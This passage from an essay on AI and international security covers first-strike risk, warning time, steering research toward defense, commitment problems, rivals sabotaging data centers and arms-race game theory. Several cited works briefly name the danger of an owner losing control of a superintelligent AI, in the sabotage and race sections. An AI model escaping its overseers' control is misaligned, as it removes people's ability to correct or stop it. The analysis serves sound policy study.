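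Fearon mainly asks whether such AI could let one nuclear power disarm another, and he thinks it very unlikely. The attacker would have to destroy or disable submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden warheads at nearly the same time. Thousands of parts would all have to work in an operation nobody could rehearse, so even a very capable system could not reliably estimate the chance of success.

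The defender also has many possible replies. It could add decoys, cut its command systems off from outside networks, or choose routes at random so that no amount of intelligence could predict them. Fearon notes that if the oceans became transparent, the United States, Russia and China could move missile submarines into large lakes, beyond the reach of antisubmarine forces. States do make such replies. Worries about American missile defense appear to have contributed to Russia's development of Poseidon, a long-range nuclear torpedo that no missile shield could stop.

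Fearon concedes that AI could improve the odds of a first strike for a time, if the defender did not change its forces. His argument is also no reassurance for states without nuclear weapons, which rely on conventional forces that a rival could outclass. Azerbaijan's early use of drones helped it conquer Nagorno-Karabakh, and he expects AI to produce more advantages of that kind. But he guesses that AI will favor the defender on land, since attackers have to cross open ground under better surveillance and more accurate fire.

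Software gives much less reason to expect delay. In their chapter, Vaynman and Volpe suggest that AI could let an armed force convert civilian systems in "hours rather than months", because it can retrain a model instead of rebuilding a machine. They base this forecast on how quickly the two sides in Nagorno-Karabakh turned commercial drones into weapons in 2020. Even deployment may not reveal the purpose of a cyber tool, since a state that enters a rival's network to watch for threats can later use the same access to do damage.

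Some cyber weapons take longer to prepare. Stuxnet, the malicious program that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, was written for particular machines, and its makers reportedly tested it on centrifuges of the same type. Attackers also have to gain and keep access to a target. But spies and programmers can do most of this out of sight, so the extra time adds little warning.

The limits of what a cyberattack can achieve alone are a better reason for calm. Fearon expects an attack on a nuclear state's command systems to disable them only temporarily, so the attacker would have to follow it with physical strikes or overthrow the government. A state that wants to seize territory would likewise need an army ready to move while its enemy's communications were down, and its neighbors can watch for that army. But Fearon thinks a state might gain a great deal in a conventional war, at least at first,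 if it could clear every intruder out of its own networks while disabling its enemy's. He does not know whether this is realistic.

### Whether the warning comes too late

Seeing a weapons factory does little for a neighbor that needs longer to respond than the factory needs to finish its work. Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025), of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, make this objection in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*. They describe defense planning as matching the pace of a state's own weapons programs to the pace of science, and argue that AI will break this match. Work on the first American Columbia-class missile submarine formally began in 2020 and should end in 2031. Even modest changes to a nuclear warhead typically take a decade.

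They also show how badly past progress can mislead a forecaster. Between 1994 and 2016, the accuracy of computer predictions for the most complex proteins rose from about 14 to 32 percent. At that rate, researchers would have reached the accuracy of AlphaFold in the 2070s. The example shows that research can advance unexpectedly fast, but not that weapons can, because weapons, unlike protein predictions, need factories. As of late 2025, Generous and colleagues knew of no AI breakthrough that could undermine American military superiority, but they add that a rival would try to keep one secret.

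The missile example shows when the objection holds. Suppose that the neighbor first notices the missile when production starts, 40 months before it is ready, and that a counter would go through the same stages and take as long as the missile itself.

| Neighbor's position when missile production starts | Time to build the counter | Time without a counter after the missile is ready |
|---|---|---|
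| Starts from nothing, without faster AI research | 144 months | 104 months |
| Starts from nothing, with equally fast AI research | 61 months | 21 months |
| Has a tested design, with equally fast AI research | 40 months | None |

Without faster research on either side, a neighbor starting from nothing would be exposed for 96 months. If both sides speed up equally, its exposure falls to 21 months because it can catch up on hidden work much sooner, which makes late warning more useful. If only the rival speeds up, exposure rises to 104 months and late warning becomes less useful. Every month the neighbor spends noticing the factory and arguing about it adds a month to its exposure.

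Few countermeasures resemble the weapon they counter, so real cases will vary more than the table does. A new class of submarine would take about 11 years, far too long for a threat that gives 40 months of warning. Decoys, new patrol routes and better-protected command systems could be ready in time. The objection is therefore strongest against governments that plan to respond to a new weapon with another large weapon.

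The remedy in the last row, keeping a tested design in reserve, has the same drawback as the antisubmarine research that troubled Jervis, because rivals cannot tell the precaution from preparation for an attack. Generous and colleagues recommend a similar precaution for offensive weapons. They want the United States to prepare a wide range of them, including some developed but never deployed, so that no single breakthrough could prevent it from striking back. They acknowledge that this could set off a destabilizing arms race.

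The defender cannot wait for the first visible sign of a cyber tool before preparing, because in the example that sign comes only six days before the tool is used. By then the defender must already have repaired its software, separated its most important networks and practiced working without them. It has to do this while its rival's research looks the same whatever the rival intends.

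## The case that AI research can be steered toward defense

Some writers on technology policy argue that a research program can look different depending on its purpose. A government that pays for faster research also chooses what to apply it to. It could have its AI systems work on software repair, vaccines and clean indoor air rather than missiles and pathogens. If it did this openly for years, its program might look defensive even at the research stage.

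Steering AI research toward defense can work only if the state speeds up defensive work much more than offensive work, and its rivals can see that it has. The idea began with people who cared about the first condition and said little about rivals.

### Choosing what comes first

The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed what he called "differential technological development" in "Existential Risks", a 2002 article about dangers that could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. The idea is to slow dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the hazards of other technologies. Bostrom doubted that anyone could suppress a technology with large commercial value forever, but he thought people could influence the order in which technologies arrive.

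Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, turn this into a principle for research funders and regulators. Besides defensive technologies, they would advance safety technologies, which make a risky technology less risky, and substitutes, which do the same job with less danger. Their precedent is low-emission energy, which governments promoted to reduce the harm from other ways of producing energy. Applying the principle requires someone to foresee what a technology will do and then speed up or delay its arrival. They find that both are sometimes possible, and that the principle can still help after a harmful technology has begun to spread.

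Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain platform Ethereum, gave the idea a more political form in his 2023 essay "My techno-optimism". He called it defensive acceleration, or d/acc, and wrote that the *d* could also stand for decentralization, democracy or differential. Buterin wants technology to keep advancing quickly, but with people favoring the kinds that make protecting oneself easier than attacking others, such as air filters that stop infections and software that is hard to hack. He hopes that where defense is easy, people can be safe without a powerful authority to decide who is dangerous. A secret government program would fit poorly with that hope, even if every project in it were defensive.

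Governments already have tools for steering AI research. Chan and colleagues list tax incentives, grants of computing power, prizes and advance market commitments, in which a buyer promises to pay for a product, such as a vaccine, that has not yet been developed. They suggest using these tools for AI safety research and for uses such as treatments for neglected diseases. Most of these tools are public, so a rival could see which defensive projects a government had paid for, but could not tell from the public records whether it had paid for anything else.

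Without steering, dangerous capabilities might arrive before the defenses against them. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, give the example of AI systems that forecast when and how malicious groups might attack. If such forecasting is easier to automate than expertise in weapons of mass destruction, faster AI research would give defenders more help at any given level of danger, but if it is harder, AI would supply the weapons expertise first. They also point out that research on AI safety may speed up less than research on capabilities, because safety is harder to measure. They want companies to track the difference, for instance by surveying staff on how much AI raises their productivity. A government could publish similar figures for its defensive and offensive research, though a rival would have to trust both the figures and the government's account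 of which research is defensive.

### When both sides search harder

*How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) shows why faster research may not help attackers and defenders equally, even when both sides' efforts grow at the same rate. Steering research toward defense would matter less if both sides benefited equally.

One of their examples is the search for flaws in software. Suppose a program contains *N* flaws. An attacker finds *A* of them and a defender finds *D*, each at random, and the defender repairs every flaw it finds. The attacker can then use only the flaws that the defender missed. On average, the number of these is

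*A* × (*N* − *D*) / *N*.

The table applies the formula to a program with 100 flaws when both sides search equally hard.

| Flaws each side finds | Share the defender misses | Flaws the attacker can use |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 9 |
| 25 | 75% | 19 |
| 50 | 50% | 25 |
| 75 | 25% | 19 |
| 90 | 10% | 9 |
| 100 | 0% | 0 |

More searching by both sides helps the attacker at first, because when each side has found only a few flaws, they have seldom found the same ones. Once each has found more than half of the flaws, the defender's repairs remove the attacker's opportunities faster than the attacker can find new ones. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling. They also find it in ground invasions, where a defending army leaves gaps in its line until it is large enough to cover the whole front. In general, they expect the pattern when the attacker can't get through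 a well-covered route and the defender can eventually cover every route.

Missile defense probably fails that test. Suppose a ship fires one interceptor at each incoming missile, each interceptor stops its target 80 percent of the time, and every missile that gets through hits. On average, two missiles out of 10 would hit the ship, or 20 out of 100. A defender with enough interceptors to fill the sky might do better, but the interceptors would get in one another's way. Faster research that made missiles and interceptors equally cheap would therefore favor the attacker at every scale.

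In the software model, tools that find flaws automatically act like more searching by both sides. Garfinkel and Dafoe judged the short-term effect ambiguous, because both sides' tools, if similar, may find the same flaws, which helps the defender. In the long run, defenders would win if their tools found most flaws and found them faster than programmers introduced new ones.

Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, object that this good outcome assumes companies will invest in security. Some leading firms already pay for experimental AI defenses, but an organization that pays for none will find no more flaws than the defender in the table's top row, while its attackers find more. If the attacker finds 90 flaws and the defender 10, the attacker can use 81.

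The model also assumes that a flaw disappears as soon as the defender finds it. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) drops this assumption and lets the defender pay for finding flaws, for faster repair, or for both. When attacks are very cheap, the defender's best plan is to spend nothing extra on finding flaws and make repair 2.4 times faster. This cuts the expected time attackers spend inside the system by about 60 percent, and the defender's total cost by almost 40 percent, compared with a defender who can pay only for finding flaws. When attacks cost twice as much, the best plan also includes some extra flaw-finding. These figures come from a simulation with chosen parameters, so their direction is more informative than their size.

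The result is encouraging for anyone who wants a program to look defensive. Attackers and defenders both look for flaws and differ in what they do with them, but repairing flaws quickly is much less useful to an attacker. A state that used its AI systems to repair flaws, and to get the repairs installed in hospitals and power stations, would be doing something an expansionist state has less reason to do.

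An expansionist state still has some reason to pursue defensive research, because secure networks can also shield an attacker, as can the missile defenses that the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited. A state that no rival could hack would have less to fear from starting a cyber conflict. Unlike missile defenses, however, a software fix can protect both sides, because rival countries often run the same programs and either can give the fix to the maker.

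### Machine speed and one arm at a time

Software is well suited to steering AI research toward defense because, as Chan and colleagues argue, both threats and countermeasures there could move at the speed of AI systems. A repair is software too, so a defender can copy it as fast as an attacker can copy an attack. In biology, AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus copies itself and spreads unaided, while people have to manufacture a vaccine, ship it and give it to one person after another.

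Suppose, with invented numbers, that designing a pathogen and designing a vaccine against it each take three months, and that making and giving the vaccine takes nine more. If AI cuts each design to three days, the attacker's design work becomes 30 times faster, but the defender's whole task shrinks only from twelve months to a little over nine, making it about 1.3 times faster. A real attacker would also need laboratory work that AI cannot speed up much, so the actual gap would be smaller.

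Chan and colleagues cite an August 2025 RAND report by Casey Aveggio and colleagues that compares attack and defense in biology. According to the blog post *Asymmetries in Biosecurity*, the report identifies five broad asymmetries and concludes that biology currently favors the attacker. Even a large lead in AI may not make up for the attacker's advantage. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) notes that a very capable system for predicting protein structures may not easily find cures for toxic agents designed with a somewhat weaker one. So a leading state could devote its entire biology program to defense and still be unable to protect its people from a less advanced attacker.

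Some defenses can be built before anyone knows what the threat will be. Air filters work against pathogens that nobody has identified yet, and a government can build vaccine factories before it knows which vaccine they will make. *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, 2026) predicts that AI will also help with detection, by flagging unusual patterns of disease across scattered data on people, animals and plants. Biological defense is slow because it takes physical work, but that work is also easy to see. A rival could count vaccine factories and schools with air filters, but it could not count defensive computer programs. The rival still could not rule out a hidden laboratory, and a state that had protected its own population might have less to fear from releasing a pathogen.

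Software is not a clear win for defenders either. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, collected nine arguments that cyber conflict favors attackers and nine that it favors defenders, and considered how AI would change each. Defenders design their own networks, can monitor them, and can recover from an attack, while attackers choose the target and the timing and need to succeed only once. Lohn concludes that the field is too varied for a single answer and calls the individual assessments preliminary. A government that wanted to steer AI research toward defense would have to support particular cyber security tasks, since supporting the whole field could help either side.

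### Whether the research system can be confined

The argument so far assumes that a state can speed up the tasks it chooses without speeding up others. This is possible with some AI systems. For example, AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, cannot write a computer virus. Automated AI research is a harder case, because a better method for building AI systems may improve a model that plans attacks as much as one that repairs software.

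Evidence from benchmarks, the standard tests of AI ability, suggests that gains are largely general, so that a model that does well on one test tends to do well on others. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviews two studies of what underlies the scores. Ruan and colleagues looked for the single combination of test scores that best captures how models differ, and found that it rises with the computing power used in training. Anson Ho and colleagues assumed that each model has one underlying level of ability, estimated it from many tests, and found that it also tracks computing power closely.

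Correlations between models' abilities are weaker evidence against steering than they look. The models compared come mostly from developers who wanted them to be good at many things and gave the larger ones more training in all of those things. Pupils at good schools do well in both French and chemistry, but that doesn't show that a school couldn't teach chemistry alone. The correlations come from developers who weren't trying to separate abilities, so they are little evidence of what would happen if a government tried.

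The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the abilities of leading AI systems as "jagged", since the same system can answer expert science questions and fail to count the objects in a picture. It also reports that improvements increasingly come from techniques developers apply after a model's initial training, including refinement for specific tasks. If a growing share of progress comes from that stage, developers have more chances to choose what a model becomes good at.

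How much those choices can achieve depends on how closely the wanted and unwanted abilities are related. Drug design and missile guidance have little in common, so a state could plausibly train for one and not the other. Repairing software and attacking it overlap much more. To repair a flaw, a system has to understand how someone could exploit it, and to check the repair, it has to confirm that the attack no longer works. AI companies could test today whether training on repair, the most recognizably defensive task in cyber security, produces a defensive tool. They would take two copies of one model, train one of them only on repair, and measure whether it also became better at attack.

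If training cannot separate the abilities, the owner can still restrict who uses them. In September 2026 Anthropic released one model as two products, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, whose safeguards allow users to do different things. A foreign government that tested only one could badly misjudge what the underlying model can do.

The company has set similar limits in biology. According to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026), Anthropic announced in August that Claude had designed protein binders for 14 targets. Binders are molecules that attach to a chosen target, and designing them is an important step in developing drugs. In the same announcement, Anthropic acknowledged the danger of such work and said that it does not offer protein design and other abilities for biological research to the general public in its most capable model.

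Access rules of this kind can prevent much misuse by strangers. A rival government can learn much less from them, because they do not bind the owner, who can usually change them without training a new model. An observer who sees only the restriction also cannot tell which type of state imposed it. A security seeker would keep a dangerous ability from the public to stop terrorists from using it, and an expansionist would do the same to keep the ability for itself.

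A state could go further and leave dangerous material out of a model's training. It would then have to train the model again before using it for a weapon, which takes longer than changing a rule. But fine-tuning takes little compute, and a state that has automated AI research is better placed than anyone to do it quickly. The delay would reassure a rival only if the rival could check what went into the training and had time to respond to a change.

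### Whether sharing defenses would persuade a rival

Since a rival can't see into the program, the state could share its results. This is an old idea. Anders Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, describes the Mohists, followers of the Chinese philosopher Mo Zi in the Warring States era, who tried to dissuade rulers from attacking their neighbors. They also developed and spread knowledge of defensive warfare and helped cities under attack, to make aggressive war impractical.

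Sharing a defense is evidence that a state is not expansionist if an expansionist would be less willing to share it than a security seeker. A state that reports a flaw in software its rival's army uses gives up a way into that army's networks, which an expansionist would miss more. Suppose the rival starts with a 0.3 chance that the state is expansionist, and that 80 percent of security seekers would report such flaws. If half of expansionists would too, seeing the reports lowers the rival's estimate to 0.21. If the loss of access meant that only 20 percent of expansionists would report them, the estimate would fall to 0.10. An expansionist gives up nothing by publishing a filter against spam e-mail, so publishing one should hardly change the estimate.

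The best results to share are those that help defenders and are of little use to anyone else. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) set out what determines whether published research helps attackers or defenders more: whether each side would have learned the same thing anyway, whether it can apply the knowledge, and whether an effective defense exists that people will adopt. Publishing software flaws usually helps defenders more, because programmers can often write a fix within weeks and many computers install it automatically. Publishing nuclear engineering research helps attackers more, because the design of a uranium centrifuge helps a country build a bomb but doesn't help anyone build a better shelter.

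Defensive knowledge can also help attackers. In 2019 researchers at the University of Washington built Grover, an AI model that writes fake news articles, partly so that people could learn to detect them. When they screened Grover's articles with their detector, the ones that passed were harder to detect. Publishing a detector therefore lets forgers test their articles before releasing them. Shevlane and Dafoe suggest that researchers put extra effort into defensive tools and publish those selectively, or circulate some results only among scientists. They tentatively conclude that publication would harm security in a significant fraction of cases in AI, and more often than in computer security. Their analysis covers misuse in general, so a state might still accept some of that harm if publishing reassured a rival.

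Publication has the most effect on people who can use a result but could not have discovered it themselves, a group Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone". A rival great power would often fall outside this zone, because it has its own laboratories and may already know what the state publishes. Publishing such results would help smaller countries, and perhaps terrorists, without reassuring the rival, whose government the state most wants to reassure. To do that, the state would have to share something the rival did not already have, which probably means giving up part of its lead.

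Even then, the rival would not know what the state had kept back. Suppose the state's AI systems find 80 of the 100 flaws in a widely used program, and the state reports 60 and saves 20. Its rival sees only the 60 repairs. The 20 saved flaws are more than enough for an attack. Stuxnet, as Garfinkel and Dafoe note, exploited only four unknown flaws in Windows. The United States has a formal procedure for this choice, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, in which officials decide whether to report a flaw or keep it for intelligence work and attack.

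The rival could do its own search of the program for flaws. If its tools were as good as the state's and tended to find the same flaws, it would find some of the 20 and ask why the state had never reported them. An unreported flaw would be only weak evidence of concealment if the two sides' tools found different flaws. The overlap that helps defenders in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model would also make it harder to hide a reserve of flaws. But the rival would need AI research about as advanced as the research it feared.

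Offensive realists think this kind of signaling is bound to fail because of the incentives aggressors face, as Blagden notes in *When Does Competition Become Conflict?* (2021). An expansionist state could give away vaccines and software repairs for ten years so that others leave it alone while its research speeds up. The more valuable the lead it expects, the more it could give away and still benefit. Even a rival that accepted every gift as sincere would not know what the state meant to do once it was far ahead.

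The shared defenses would still be useful to the rival. A country that has installed a repair is safe from that attack, whoever supplied it, as long as its own engineers have checked that the repair contains nothing else. Sharing defenses reduces what the state can do to its neighbors, even if they remain unsure what it wants. Sharing works well for software flaws and some diseases. It does nothing against weapons that nobody has a defense against, and the state keeps the research system that could produce them.

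## The case that the shift in power matters more than purpose

Even if a state could prove to its rival that it wanted faster AI research only for medicines, higher wages and the defense of its own borders, the rival would still have a reason to fear the research. The research would make the state stronger, and nothing the state promises today can stop it from demanding more once it is. On this view, an observer should ask how much a state's power will grow, how fast and for how long, and can ignore its purpose.

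### Why a growing state cannot bind itself

Fearon's 1995 article "Rationalist Explanations for War" asks why states fight when they could agree on the likely outcome beforehand and share what war would destroy. One of his answers is the commitment problem. A state that grows stronger cannot bind itself not to use its strength later, because no court stands above states to enforce the promise. Its rival may therefore prefer to fight now, while its chances are good. Fearon argued that the rival fears the peace it will have to accept once the other side is stronger, even if it doesn't expect an attack.

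Robert Powell, another American political scientist, made the condition more precise in "War as a Commitment Problem" (2006). Bargaining fails when power shifts so far and so fast that the rising state can't compensate the declining one in advance.

In a small example, two states divide something worth 1, such as the income of a disputed province, in each of two periods. If they fight in the first period, the winner takes the stakes of both periods, and the war costs each side 0.1. The declining state would win now with probability 0.7, so war is worth 0.7 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.3 to it.

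If the declining state keeps the peace, the rising state can give it at most all of today's stake, which is 1. Tomorrow the rising state will leave it only what it could get by fighting then, which is its new chance of winning minus its losses from war.

| Fall in the declining state's chance of winning | Its chance tomorrow | What it gets tomorrow | Most that peace can give it | Value of war now |
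|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.3 |

The declining state keeps the peace if its chance of winning will fall by less than 0.3 and fights if it will fall by more. War destroys 0.2 in all. It is worth 1.3 to the declining state and 0.5 to the rising one, so both would be better off with a deal that gave them 1.4 and 0.6. Under that deal the rising state would hand over all of today's stake and 0.4 of tomorrow's. But if the declining state's chance has fallen to 0.1 by tomorrow, the rising state could get 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 by fighting, and the deal leaves it only 0.6. The declining state knows today that the rising state would then demand more, however sincerely it had promised not to.

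The calculation does not depend on the purpose of the research. If inspectors certified that the rising state's laboratories worked only on vaccines, every number in the table would stay the same, as long as the vaccines made the state richer and therefore stronger. The example assumes, however, that a stronger state will take whatever its strength allows.

This result also requires that the declining state be strong now and that the losses from war be small. If those losses were 0.5 instead of 0.1, war would be worth only 0.9 to that state, which is less than today's stake alone, so it would keep the peace however far its chance of winning was about to fall. The same is true if it has only an even chance of winning now. In this example, the state tempted to strike is one that is still ahead and expects to lose its lead.

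### Why rivals have put up with economic growth

Economic growth raises the same problem, because a richer country can build more of anything. Mearsheimer calls wealth and population a state's latent power, which it can use to build armed forces. In 2001 he concluded that the United States had a strong interest in slower Chinese growth. American governments instead supported China's entry into the World Trade Organization, which it joined that year, and China's economy grew many times larger. Great powers have sometimes restricted trade with a rival, as the United States did with advanced chips in 2022, but they have mostly tolerated one another's growth. If they could tolerate that, it isn't obvious why they couldn't tolerate faster AI research, which also serves every purpose.

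Size alone can't be the difference, because growth has produced enormous shifts in power over several decades. Speed is a better candidate. Suppose the example has a third period, so that war now is worth 0.7 × 3 − 0.1 = 2.0 to the declining state, and its chance of winning will fall by 0.2 in total. If the chance falls in two steps of 0.1, fighting in the second period for the two remaining stakes would be worth 0.6 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.1. The rising state has to leave it at least that much, so the declining state can get up to 2.1 from peace, which is more than it would get from war now. If the whole fall comes before the second period, fighting then is worth only 0.9, so it can get at most 1.9 from peace and goes to war now instead.

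An economy that grows seven percentage points a year faster than its rival takes about ten years to double its relative size. In that time the rival can find allies, rearm and reform its own economy. A tenfold acceleration of AI research could leave the rival far less time, even though factories and armies would lag. The makeup of latent power might also change faster. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that capable AI turns capital into labor, so a country's economic weight would depend on how many advanced chips it has. A country needs a generation to raise more workers but can install chips in a few years.

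Secrecy also matters, but it could make war either more or less likely. Other states can see economic growth in ports, power stations and trade figures, but they may not see a discovery made inside a data center. Suppose the declining state in the two-period example can't tell whether its chance of winning will fall by 0.1 or by 0.6. Peace is then worth at most 1.5 if the fall is small and 1.0 if it is large, and the state should fight if it thinks the larger fall is more than 40 percent likely. A rival that hides a modest program could therefore provoke a war, though one that hides a very large program might avoid war, since states don't fight to prevent a shift they don't know about.

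Poor information can also cause a war even without a commitment problem. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that nobody can count AI as they count planes or missiles, and that tests of what it can do are imprecise. Two governments could look at the same evidence and each conclude that it would win.

### How long a lead would last

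A short-lived advantage is much less frightening than a permanent one. Suppose the second period stands for five later ones, so its stake is 5. War now is worth 0.7 × 6 − 0.1 = 4.1 to the declining state. If its chance of winning then falls by 0.1 to 0.6, peace now is worth at most 1 + (0.6 × 5 − 0.1) = 3.9. The state therefore has reason to fight now, though the same fall gave it no reason to when it affected only one period.

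*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), from the American research organization RAND, models whether a lead in AI would last. It compares two economies, a leader and a follower, and tracks the gaps between them in AI quality, how widely they use AI, hardware and, in some versions, other capital. The model assumes that AI can do any work a person can do, that it works reliably, and that nobody misuses it or loses control of it. The leader gets a head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months, which then fades. Sytsma ran thousands of 20-year simulations with widely varying assumptions about how quickly technology spreads and how strongly the gaps reinforce one another.

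The results fall into two groups. In the first, the follower catches up through imitation and investment. In the second, the lead keeps growing until the follower can do nothing to restore the balance in time to matter. An intelligence explosion is enough to produce the second outcome, but it isn't necessary. In one illustrative run without one, the leader's advantages in quality and use would each shrink by about 20 percent a year if nothing else happened. But wider use teaches developers how to improve their AI, and better AI leads to wider use. These two effects are strong enough that the income gap grows about as large as it does in the run with an intelligence explosion, which starts from the same six-month head start.

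Sytsma makes this argument in economic terms, defining this kind of advantage as a capacity for dominance, separate from any intention to dominate. In the simulations, a follower that acts while the gap is small achieves far more than one that acts later, and once an intelligence explosion has opened a wide gap, a follower can do little to close it. A rival therefore has a reason to act before it learns the leader's purpose, because waiting makes it harder to respond.

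The model can't be used to estimate how likely a lasting lead is, partly because no data exist on how much AI would learn from being used. Sytsma therefore varied the strength of that effect from zero to very strong. The gap is also in income, which a government would need time to turn into military forces. During that time, a poorer rival with nuclear weapons could still deter it.

### Sabotage in place of war

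Hendrycks and colleagues draw the most aggressive conclusion from the shift in power. They describe superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental tasks, as "a way to fast-track all future military innovation". Its owner might gain enough power to subdue rivals without disturbing nuclear deterrence, or might gain what they call a strategic monopoly, which would upset deterrence as well. If the owner lost control of the AI, everyone would be in danger. A rival's survival is therefore at risk whether the project succeeds or fails, whatever its owner intends.

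They expect rivals to respond by disabling the project before it is complete. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after nuclear mutual assured destruction. A rival could start by spying, then secretly tamper with training data or the training process, then openly launch a cyberattack on a data center's cooling or power. As a last resort, it could fire missiles at the building or threaten targets that have nothing to do with AI. Burying a data center would give poor protection because insiders and hackers could still get at it. It could also take three to five times as long to build and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars.

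The claimed result is a stalemate that delays superintelligence without long treaty negotiations, because no government will start a project it expects others to wreck. The stalemate depends on rivals discovering a project in time, being able to damage it enough, and letting it be known that they would. It also depends on governments being rational and not answering a ruined training run with something worse. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to strengthen these conditions by agreeing in advance what each step of escalation means and putting data centers far from cities.

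Fear of a rising rival can tempt people to strike first. Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and American officials in the early 1960s considered crippling China's nuclear program. The United States attacked neither country, which shows that governments facing the prospect of a hostile nuclear power have resisted this temptation.

Sabotage is more tempting than war because a state expects to lose less by it. In the two-period example, no sensible state would go to war over a fall of 0.1. But if sabotage has an 80 percent chance of preventing the fall, it saves an average of 0.08 of tomorrow's stake, and is worth doing if the state expects to lose less than that, including from any retaliation. If both sides can damage each other's data centers with little loss to themselves, they may do so to prevent modest gains in power as well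 as a bid for monopoly.

Hendrycks and colleagues want to avoid this, and suggest that states use the threat of sabotage to demand enough openness to tell a destabilizing project from a data center that serves consumers. This distinction differs from the one between offense and defense. An inspector would ask how far a project could shift power, which depends on its scale and on how much of the research is done by AI. Both might be easier to establish than a government's plans, but the inspector would still have to see inside the data center.

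Rendall and colleagues are less sure that rivals would attack. Political leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it exists, and cyberattacks might not stop a program. The United States and China, the two countries at the forefront, both have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either going to war to stop the other from doing something that looks harmless. But the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and a government might do so again if its rival's AI was plainly in an intelligence explosion. Taiwan adds another danger because it makes a large share of the world's advanced chips and its status is already disputed. Rendall and colleagues conclude that the effects are very hard to predict.

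The two-period example supports both parts of their assessment. In that example, a war that costs more than 0.4 is never worth fighting, and nuclear war would surely cost more. But the limit depends on how long the loss of power would last. If there were five later periods instead of one, and the fall in power would leave the declining state with nothing, that state would accept a war costing up to 3.2 of the 6 at stake. A government that expects a rival to dominate it forever might take risks that it would never take to avoid a temporary disadvantage.

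A government may act on a false expectation. According to the editors' introduction to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, the political scientist Karl Mueller argues that stability depends on what leaders believe about AI. Even if Fearon is right that AI could not disarm a nuclear power, a leader who fears being disarmed soon may attack to prevent it. Mueller sorts the ways to avert such attacks into three kinds: making them likely to fail, threatening to punish them, and offering rewards that make peace more attractive. Punishment works poorly against sabotage, because the saboteur can often deny having done it.

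Rewards bear most directly on the commitment problem. If a state shares its AI with a rival, the rival's power falls less, so the rival has less reason to fight to prevent the loss. Rendall and colleagues mention that AI might also enable countries to make binding commitments. If the rising state could bind itself to the deal that gave its rival 1.4, neither side would want war. But it is unclear how a government could hand enforcement to an AI system without keeping some means of changing that system later.

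### Whether the rival joins the race

A rival can speed up its own research instead of fighting or sabotaging. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, ask whether this would be rational for the United States and China. They take two assumptions from people who want the United States to race: that the first state to build superintelligence gains a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational, well informed and concerned above all with their own survival. They do not defend either assumption, but argue that anyone who accepts both should oppose racing.

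An AI that powerful would give rivals good reason to attack before it was finished. It would be most dangerous to its owner if it escaped control, and it would also give the few people who commanded it power over their own country. These dangers make even winning the race worth little. In one illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets nothing. This is called a trust dilemma, and it has the same structure as the Stag Hunt.

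Suppose a state believes that its rival will hold back with probability *q*. Holding back is worth 10*q* and racing is worth 2*q* + (1 − *q*), so the state should hold back if *q* is more than 1/9. So little trust is enough only because Katzke and Futerman think a lone winner would gain little. If racing alone were worth 9, *q* would have to be more than 1/2. If it were worth more than 10, each state would race whatever it expected of the other, and the game would be a Prisoner's Dilemma.

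They also think that only a sudden leap in capability could bring a decisive advantage. If AI improved gradually, other states would develop their own or would see what was coming and interfere. Sytsma, by contrast, argues that a follower can fall hopelessly behind without any leap. Combined with Powell's argument, their point implies that a faster shift in power gives a rival more reason to stop it but less opportunity.

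A second RAND model identifies what separates a Prisoner's Dilemma from a game in which trust is enough. In Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, two identical countries each choose, once and without seeing the other's choice, between normal development and a faster kind that neglects safety. Exactly one of them will build artificial general intelligence. It receives *A* and the other receives *B*. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one hurries, the slower country's chance drops to *x*. If either hurries, both pay a cost *c* for the added danger. The countries face a Prisoner's Dilemma if

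(0.5 − *x*) × (*A* − *B*) > *c*.

The left side is what a country expects to gain by hurrying while the other does not. Suppose, with invented numbers, that being first is worth 10, being second is worth 2, and hurrying alone raises a country's chance of being first from 50 to 80 percent. The left side is then 0.3 × 8 = 2.4.

| Choices | Payoff to each country if the danger costs 2 | If the danger costs 3 |
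|---|---|---|
| Neither hurries | 6 and 6 | 6 and 6 |
| One hurries | 6.4 for the faster, 1.6 for the slower | 5.4 for the faster, 0.6 for the slower |
| Both hurry | 4 and 4 | 3 and 3 |

When the danger lowers payoffs by 2, each country does better by hurrying whatever the other does, so both end up with 4 when they could have had 6. When it lowers payoffs by 3, a country that trusts the other to go slowly has no reason to hurry, but without that trust both may still hurry.

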